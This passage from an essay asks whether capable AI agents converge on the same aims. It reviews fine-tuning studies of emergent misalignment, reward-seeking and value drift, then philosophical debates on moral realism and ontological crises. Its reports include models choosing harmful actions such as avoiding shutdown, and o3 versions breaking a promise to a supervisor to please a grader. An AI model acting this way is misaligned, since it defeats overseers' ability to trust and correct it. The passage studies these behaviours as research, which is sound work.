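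Fine-tuning can also change preferences a great deal. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers largely sets a model's values, and that later training on people's preferences between answers usually changes them little. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned eleven copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on answers to American opinion surveys. The share of training answers that matched the majority view of Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0% to 100%. Afterwards, the copies sided with Democrats between 0% and 99% of the time on reworded versions of the same questions. The effect was smaller on new questions. Performance on eight general benchmarks did not vary systematically with the mixture of opinions.

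The same researchers then used models with opposite opinions as teachers. They had the teachers answer questions about common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic, and trained smaller student models only on those answers. In every combination tested, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. Two companies could therefore end up with similar models if both trained on answers from the same third model, even if none of those answers expressed an opinion.

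In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on largely the same text but varied what it contained about AI. The models then chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in scenarios about, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate was 9%. On scenarios that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

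Much of the difference remained after later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the second 9%. The second model averaged 45% on seven tests of ability, compared with 49% for the first. That gap is small compared with the difference in choices, though the researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure chance variation between runs.

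These experiments show that data can change preferences while capability stays nearly constant. They don't show that capability has no effect of its own.

### New aims, similar knowledge

The best-known example of narrow training causing a broad change comes from Jan Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material.

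The effect is less consistent than the examples suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of twelve open models. In the runs where it occurred, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before they became measurably misaligned. An early and a late version of the same model could therefore have nearly the same coding skill but behave quite differently outside coding.

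A model might also give bad answers because fine-tuning has damaged it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked for this in eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, and tested science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following separately. Their misalignment score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. If the rate rises from 20% to 44%, for example, the score is 24/80 = 0.3. These are the averages for five of the models:

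| Model | Misalignment score | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability. Llama-3.3-70B is the most persuasive case because it became clearly misaligned and lost little measured ability. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. But Llama also gave fewer coherent answers, and the misalignment score covers only the coherent ones. Some of the measured behaviours, such as stating falsehoods, might reflect lost knowledge rather than a new aim. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training Qwen3.6-27B against its own beliefs about political facts made it misaligned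 but left its MMLU score within about one point of the original.

It is less clear whether the models acquired new aims. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a model's answers tended to be less harmful the further the question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations (average correlation −0.73). This suggests that the models learned a way of responding that spreads to similar questions. If so, the experiments are weaker evidence about goals, because a model can give harmful answers in some areas without pursuing harm in general.

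### Pleasing the user or the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is to get high scores behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping. This is the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh described. Researchers can resolve it by finding a case where the two goals require different actions.

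Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the leadership of OpenAI, the developer, wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any AI system had responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

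The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. It broke its promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
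| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also tested four versions of o3 on harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against both users and the leadership. The results changed much less when users and the leadership were in conflict, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

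This is strong evidence that a model's priorities can change during training, but it comes from one run of one model. The later versions were also more capable, so their knowledge was not constant. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the later versions had just absorbed the documents better, but concluded that this didn't adequately explain the trend.

Another part of their study comes closer to holding knowledge fixed. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The copy trained to please the grader used a certain way of writing lists 81 percentage points more often when it believed that the grader liked that style and users didn't than when it believed the reverse. The results were less clear for the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of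 the four coding tests. The researchers acknowledge that such brief training probably creates surface habits, not deep preferences.

The o3 results also suggest that models' preferences could converge for a reason besides data and capability. If most companies train their models with graders, each model might come to care about pleasing its own grader. Their behavior would still depend on what each grader rewarded.

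### How to separate data from capability

Researchers have trained models with similar knowledge and different aims, so the combination is possible at those models' level of ability. These experiments don't measure how often ordinary training produces it, because the researchers chose the data to create the difference. They also don't establish whether the combination becomes harder to produce as models improve. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment mainly in the largest models they tested, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

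Correlations between the preferences of existing models have the same weakness as the clinic's records of painkillers and headaches. More capable models have usually learned more from the same kinds of text, so we can't tell whether capability or the text made their preferences alike. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on both.

They could prepare two collections of text that contain the same facts but approve of opposite outcomes. They would then train models of several sizes on each collection, with several random starting points for each size, and offer all the models the same choices. After correcting for random error, they would compare how alike the preferences were:

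| Explanation | Models trained on the same text | Models trained on different texts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability makes preferences alike | More alike as size increases | More alike as size increases |
| Shared data make preferences alike | More alike as size increases | No more alike as size increases |

Only the last column distinguishes the explanations. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different capability that probably shared much of their training data. Tice and colleagues varied the data but used models of only one size. Any later training would have to be the same for every model and neutral between the two sets of values, or it could itself make the models' preferences similar.

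Old books could provide one of the collections. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) tested a model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on English text published before 1930, on moral questions that made sense then and still do. Training such models in a range of sizes would show whether the larger ones had preferences closer to those of modern models. But people in 1930 shared many values with people today, so some agreement could still come from the text.

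Artificial texts with reversed values would avoid that problem, but keeping their facts the same would be hard. For example, the documents that Tice and colleagues added show AI systems behaving well, and also imply that AI systems usually do. A model trained on them might choose differently because it has different preferences, or because it has different beliefs about what an AI system would do.

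## Whether moral facts belong to the causal structure an agent must learn

Researchers have produced AI systems with similar knowledge and different aims, but a philosopher could reply that none of those systems had the right kind of knowledge. If there are facts about right and wrong, perhaps anyone who learns them comes to care about them. Together with the theorems, this idea suggests an argument that capable agents will end up with the same aims:

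1. Capable agents learn the causal structure of the world.
2. Moral facts are part of that structure.
3. Capable agents therefore learn the moral facts.
4. Agents that know the moral facts act on them.
5. Capable agents therefore act morally, whatever they wanted to begin with.

The theorems could support only step 1, and they support a narrower version of it. A robust agent has to learn about the variables that are upstream of its utility and on a list someone else drew up. The crop insurer in the earlier example could be robust and know nothing about floods. So step 3 follows only if moral facts affect something the agent already cares about, and being part of the causal structure is not enough.

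### Harman's challenge

Moral realists believe moral facts exist, but they disagree about what kind of facts they are. According to *Moral Realism* (2014), some realists regard them as natural facts that people can discover by empirical enquiry. Others regard them as non-natural or supernatural, and some rely on rational intuition or divine inspiration to know them. Step 2 is most plausible if moral facts are natural, since natural facts usually have effects.

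Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, doubted that moral facts explain anything we observe. In one of his examples, someone turns a corner, sees children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and thinks at once that this is wrong. In another, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks at once that a proton has gone past. Harman counts both thoughts as observations and grants that both depend on what the observer already believes. But to explain the physicist's thought we have to mention the proton, because it caused the trail. To explain the thought about the cat, we need only mention the fire and the observer's moral upbringing, and whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference.

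In a causal graph, arrows would run from the fire and the upbringing to the observer's thought, but none would run from wrongness to anything. A robust agent could then ignore wrongness unless its utility depended directly on it.

Harman considered a possible exception, in which the children burn the cat because doing so is wrong. The wrongness would then seem to have an effect. He replied that their belief that it is wrong probably explains their act, and they could have that belief even if it were false.

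He didn't think this proved that there are no moral facts. He pointed out that the average American citizen never explains what we observe about any particular American, yet we can have evidence about the average American. Moral facts might similarly reduce to facts that do explain observations.

### Two ways to take the wrongness away

Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in 1985 with a test, described in the lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009). If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false. But Sturgeon argues that Hitler would never have ordered the Holocaust if he had not been morally depraved, that the movement against American slavery would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad, and that nobody would have thought the children were doing something wrong if they had not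 been.

In each case, Sturgeon changes the moral fact by changing the natural facts it depends on. If Hitler hadn't been depraved, he would have lacked the racism and paranoia that led to his orders. Harman may have been asking instead what would have happened if the children had done exactly the same thing and it had not been wrong. Sturgeon agrees that the observer might still have condemned them. But he argues that physics fails this version of the test too, because a physicist who saw the same vapour trail without a proton would still have thought there was one.

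Considering interventions helps to judge this reply. An experimenter can intervene to remove the proton, and the trail then disappears, but nobody can remove the wrongness of the burning without changing the burning itself. Wrongness is therefore not a separate variable that the burning causes, and to that extent Harman is right that it differs from a proton.

This doesn't prevent it from being a cause. Total cholesterol also can't change while both kinds of cholesterol stay the same, but it still works as a cause if every way of reaching a given total has the same effects. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, makes a similar point about chemistry. Valence depends on atomic physics, but chemists still use it to explain how substances combine, and reducing it to physics only makes those explanations more secure. Whether injustice can be a cause in this way depends on whether different kinds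 of injustice have the same effects.

Everyday language won't settle whether moral facts are causes. Many people would accept the example in *Moral Explanations* that "the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise". But the philosopher Neil Sinclair argues that expressivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts, can accept such explanations too. According to *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022), moral explanations need "thick" terms, which describe and evaluate at once. "Cruel", for example, describes what the children did much more fully than "wrong" does.

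### How injustice could have effects

Railton defines rightness so that it can be part of causal explanations. Roughly, an arrangement is right if it would be rational from a fully informed point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. He distinguishes interests from wants. In his example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling, craves milk, drinks some and feels worse. Later he happens to drink 7-Up and recovers. After a few such trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. His interests have changed his wants, although he may never understand why.

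Railton thinks something similar happens in societies, though less reliably. When a society discounts the interests of some group, it creates a potential for unrest. Morale may fall and authority may weaken even while everyone still believes the society is just. This answers Harman better than the cat example does, because the injustice has effects before anyone believes the society is unjust.

Railton adds that the unrest may never come. The group may be too scattered, weak or severely repressed to organise, or its members may have grown up learning to want what they get. Plantation slavery in the New World, for example, lasted for hundreds of years. He expects moral norms to improve earliest where almost everyone can harm everyone else, as with theft and broken promises, and much later where power is very unequal, as with caste and slavery. He thinks the most anyone could claim is an uneven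 general trend towards including the interests of groups that can mobilise to some degree.

*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) defends a broader kind of naturalism. People need friendship, cooperation and control over their own lives, among other things, and Boyd thinks these goods tend to support one another when people have them in moderation. Mutual respect and political democracy help hold them together. For Boyd, moral goodness is this cluster of goods and whatever maintains it.

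If Boyd is right, people learn about goodness by observation, as they learn about anything else in psychology or history. He describes social changes as naturally occurring experiments, and argues that nobody could have understood what democracy does for human goods until somebody had tried it in a limited form. In the theorems' terms, these experiments are interventions on a society, though very messy ones.

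Boyd acknowledges that his defence depends on optimistic empirical claims. If the human goods often undermined one another, there would be no single cluster to learn, and an agent would predict people better by tracking each good separately.

### The ruler and the reformer

A small example shows how far these replies take the convergence argument. Suppose a ruler's laws may discount the interests of miners, who work side by side, or of herders, who live far apart. The laws are unjust if they discount the interests of either group. Unrest occurs in 60% of years when the laws discount the miners' interests, and in 10% of years otherwise. Discounting the herders' interests does not change these rates.

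Each year the ruler decides where to station his army. If there is unrest, he keeps his throne only if the army is in the capital. If there isn't, he keeps it only if the army is at the border, where it deters an invasion. His utility is 1 if he keeps the throne and 0 if he loses it. His decision doesn't affect whether there is unrest, so the task is unmediated and the 2024 theorem applies.

To do well under every mixture of local interventions, the ruler has to learn how unjust treatment of the miners affects unrest, even though the ruler has no moral aims. An observer who mixed unjust laws for the miners with an intervention that prevents unrest would find that a perfect ruler's switch point is 5/6, and could calculate the 60% from it.

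But he doesn't have to learn about injustice in general. The herders' treatment doesn't affect his utility, so he could be completely wrong about it and have zero regret. The concept of injustice wouldn't serve him well either. If he knows only that somebody has made the laws unjust, the chance of unrest could be 60% or 10%, depending on which group suffers. The best he can do is keep the army in the capital with probability 0.2, which limits his regret to 0.16 in either case. To do better, he has to distinguish injustice to people who can organise from injustice to people who can't.

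This follows from Railton's own account, in which unrest depends on a group's ability to mobilise. He mentions children and future generations as groups that can't mobilise, and says that any pressure on their behalf must come from other people who identify with them. A ruler who only wants to keep his throne therefore learns a concept that overlaps with injustice but leaves out injustices to the people with the least power, who are often the people it is most important, morally, to protect.

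If every injustice did have the same effect on unrest, the ruler would need all the information that the concept of injustice carries, but he could store it in other terms, such as wages, working hours and deaths in the mines. Some naturalists would say that he would still know the moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes the view that moral claims are synonymous with claims in the vocabulary of the natural sciences, in which case both refer to the same facts. Even so, the ruler could know everything about the mines without ever thinking of them as unjust, just as a person can know where the morning star is without knowing that it is the evening star.

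A reformer who wants justice for the miners needs the same model. Suppose changing the laws would reduce the chance of unrest from 60% to 10%, and banning the miners' meetings would reduce it to 5%. The ruler bans the meetings, while the reformer would change the laws, even though they agree about what would happen in each case.

If the reformer also wants justice for the herders and must decide whose case to take up, her utility depends on how the laws treat them, so she has to learn that too. She knows more moral facts than the ruler because she has moral aims, but the convergence argument requires that knowing moral facts lead an agent to have moral aims.

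### Moral facts that affect nothing

Many non-naturalists think that moral facts have no effects. If they are right, the theorems give no reason to expect an agent to learn moral facts, for the same reason that the crop insurer can ignore floods. They often compare morality with mathematics, since numbers don't cause anything either and people still know a lot about them.

Harman anticipated this comparison. We can't perceive the number 12, he wrote, but scientists use mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations are indirect evidence for mathematics. He thought nobody ever needs a purely moral assumption to explain an observation.

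The robot choosing between a green and a red button shows why this matters for convergence. To choose well, it had to act as if it knew the chance that a door would open more than six times in 25 tries. A robot whose choices reflected bad arithmetic would press the wrong button and fail more often. Competent agents therefore have to make choices that fit correct arithmetic, even though numbers have no effects. Mistaken moral beliefs don't make an agent fail more often unless its success depends on the moral facts, and if moral facts affect nothing, its success can depend on them only if its goal refers to them.

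David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), argues that deliberation, like explanation, can justify believing in something. People deliberating about what to do assume that some answers are better than others, and Enoch thinks that truths about what one ought to do are as indispensable to deliberation as electrons are to physics. This may give people who deliberate a good reason to believe in such truths, but it is a poor basis for a prediction about all capable agents. The theorems apply equally to an agent that never deliberates and instead looks up its responses in a huge table. Even an agent that does deliberate may not need to assume any moral truths. A ruler who deliberates only about how to keep his throne needs to assume only that some ways of keeping it are better than others.

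Enoch also has to explain how people's moral beliefs could match facts that never influence them. He suggests that survival is at least somewhat good and that evolution gave people moral beliefs that favour survival, so the beliefs and the facts roughly agree. If that is the explanation, it works only for creatures with a suitable history, and a capable agent whose beliefs came from some other process would have no particular reason to share people's moral beliefs.

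Moral claims may also be supported by evidence even if moral facts don't explain anything. *Moral Explanation* (2021) rejects Harman's assumption that evidence confirms a claim only if the claim helps to explain the evidence. For instance, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm because low pressure causes both, although the storm doesn't make the barometer fall. In the same way, the cat's suffering might make the children's act wrong and also cause the observer to notice it. An agent could then learn that the act is wrong, but only if it already knew that causing such suffering is wrong, which no experiment on cats would reveal.

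Derek Parfit thought people could know basic moral truths by reflection, much as they know truths of logic. In *On What Matters* (2011) he predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. Boyd similarly claims that agreement on non-moral questions would remove almost all disagreement about everyday moral issues. Parfit's prediction would support step 3 without the theorems. But people share an evolutionary history and many basic needs, so even if he is right about them, other kinds of agent might still disagree.

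### Whether moral knowledge motivates

Step 4 says that capable agents would act on the moral facts if they learned them. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether moral judgements motivate by themselves. Motivational internalists believe that judging an act to be right is necessarily connected to being motivated to do it. Externalists believe that a separate desire has to supply the motivation.

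In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defends a form of internalism on which anyone who judges that an act is right either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. His argument starts from the observation that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation usually changes too. For example, if a friend convinces a voter that she ought to support the other party, she starts wanting to vote for it. Externalists can explain this by her general desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that this misdescribes good people, who care directly about things like honesty or their friends' welfare, and not only because it is right to care about them.

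Externalists often appeal to people who know what is right and don't care. David Brink argued in 1989 that we can easily conceive of such amoralists, and that internalists are wrong to rule them out. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999) gave the example of Patrick, who could help a victim of political persecution at no apparent risk to himself. He agrees that he is morally obliged to help, but can't be bothered. She argued that we should take seriously the possibility that Patrick means what he says, and that internalists need an argument to rule it out.

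Railton's version is a knave who finds the concept of justice useful. The knave distinguishes people and institutions that really are just from those that only seem so, because his schemes depend on the difference. He can admit that his own attitude is unjust and add "But what is that to me?" without misunderstanding his own words. Railton thinks that moral demands still apply to the knave, even if he has no reason to obey them. Railton compares this with logic, where someone who has mixed up two old acquaintances may hold contradictory beliefs about them. That is still a mistake, even if finding it isn't worth the trouble.

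Internalists can reply that people like the knave don't make real moral judgements. Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who uses colour terms reliably with the help of a device attached to her skin, though it is debatable whether she has fully mastered the concepts.

Externalists can say that the ruler may know the laws are unjust to the miners and ban their meetings anyway. Internalists hold that if he sincerely judges that he ought to change the laws, he has some motivation to do so unless he is irrational, though his desire for the throne may be stronger. On their view, if he is rational and has no such motivation, he has only predicted unrest and hasn't made the moral judgement.

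That second description is a problem for the convergence argument. In the theorems, an agent "learns" something if an observer can recover it from the agent's policy, and the ruler's policy meets this standard whether or not he makes any moral judgement. Internalism makes step 4 more plausible by requiring more of moral knowledge, but the theorems don't show that capable agents would have moral knowledge in this more demanding sense.

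Smith's wider theory does little to support the argument. He thinks moral claims presuppose that fully rational people would all want the same things in the same circumstances. If they did, the argument's conclusion would hold for fully rational agents. But this presupposition is very close to what the argument was supposed to prove, and the theorems provide no evidence for it.

It is also hard to find philosophers who would accept all the argument's premises. Railton and Boyd offer some of the best reasons to think that moral facts have effects, and both reject step 4. Boyd says that non-human thinkers could understand the facts about goodness and be indifferent to them.

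He does think that knowledge and motivation usually go together in humans. Sympathy helps people see how others are doing and makes them care, so someone who lacks it will often be a worse judge of moral questions. But he adds that some con artists may understand people through a theory of psychology rather than sympathy. An agent that learned to predict people from data might also understand them without sympathy.

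Because moral motivation has limits, Railton suggests changing social arrangements so that moral conduct more often serves the aims people already have. If the ruler could not ban meetings, for example, changing the laws would become his best way to avoid unrest, even though he would still want only to keep his throne.

### Goals that lose their meaning

So far, the ruler's goal has stayed the same while he learned. But learning might also change the concepts in which an agent's goal is expressed. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it is no longer obvious which states meet the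 goal. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists, so De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc objects that people build agents to affect the world, and that an agent might manipulate a reward signal that only stands in for those effects. He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state s in the new model, one finds the probability P(t | s) that it corresponds to each state t in the old model. The new utility is then

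U_new(s) = Σ P(t | s) U_old(t), summed over all the old states t.

He chooses these probabilities, and a second set for translating in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. To predict an action's result in the new model, for example, one translates the current state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates it back.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs gave the new right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other square a utility of 0, as hoped.

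Other goals are harder to translate. Suppose the agent wanted to stand on the second square from the left, which was also the third from the right in the old corridor. In the new corridor, these are different squares. De Blanc's figures would give a utility of 1 to the second square from the left and about 0.5 to the middle one. This is a reasonable compromise, but nothing about the corridor makes it correct. Two agents with the same original goal and the same new map could end up on different squares. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

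Jessica Taylor takes up this problem in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She rejects a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that combining a goal with high intelligence adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself. She also rejects the opposite view, that goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values independent of it, and that learning changes values too, without making them all the same.

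Taylor argues from ontological crises that more intelligent agents adopt more realistic models, and that some goals fit those models better than others. Paperclips seem natural to care about at roughly human intelligence, but an agent that thought in terms of fundamental physics might find them an odd category. Taylor also observes that people who think longer about their values tend to make them more consistent, for instance by becoming less cautious about small bets. Inconsistent preferences also leave an agent open to exploitation. If they form a cycle, a trader can charge the agent a little for each swap until it is back where it started, so one would expect highly intelligent agents to have fewer cycles.

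These are good reasons to expect that learning changes an agent's preferences. But consistency restricts only the form of the preferences, as Taylor accepts, so the agent could still have any of a vast number of utility functions.

She also argues that an observer can often explain the same choices by either different beliefs or different values, as in the earlier example of the bets on rain. Since beliefs change with intelligence, she concludes that values are unlikely to be independent of it. But if the agent accepts the stated odds of a lottery, an observer can use its choices to measure its utilities separately from its beliefs, as in the earlier example with X and Y. Her argument is stronger for beliefs that nobody can test.

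Taylor thinks values may change in partly predictable ways without arriving at a predictable place. She illustrates this with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. If a statement has neither a proof nor a disproof, its final probability can be almost anything, yet the algorithm keeps adjusting it along the way to fit its other probabilities. She guesses that values come very close to following intelligence, "3 degrees" away on a scale where 90 would be independence, but admits it is unclear what this number measures.

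Agents can restate their goals in new terms without those goals becoming more alike. De Blanc's translation depends only on the old and new models, not on what the agent wants. If one agent wants a room warm and another wants it cold, both can use the same translation into quantum physics. If their old utilities are exact opposites, their new ones will be too.

Learning can remove some disagreements. Two villagers who want to please different river spirits will have nothing left to disagree about if they learn that there are no spirits and that floods come from rain. But this knowledge doesn't determine what they will want next.

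Taylor says that her thesis doesn't imply that moral realists are right or that superintelligent AI systems would be good. Wei Dai, replying to her post, pointed out that if such systems can still end up with different values, and people should want only some of them, aligning AI matters as much as ever.

A better causal model could even divide people who share a moral goal. If Boyd's optimism were wrong, and more equality often meant less control over one's own life, two reformers who both wanted a good society would have to decide whether they had meant equality or control, and they might decide differently.
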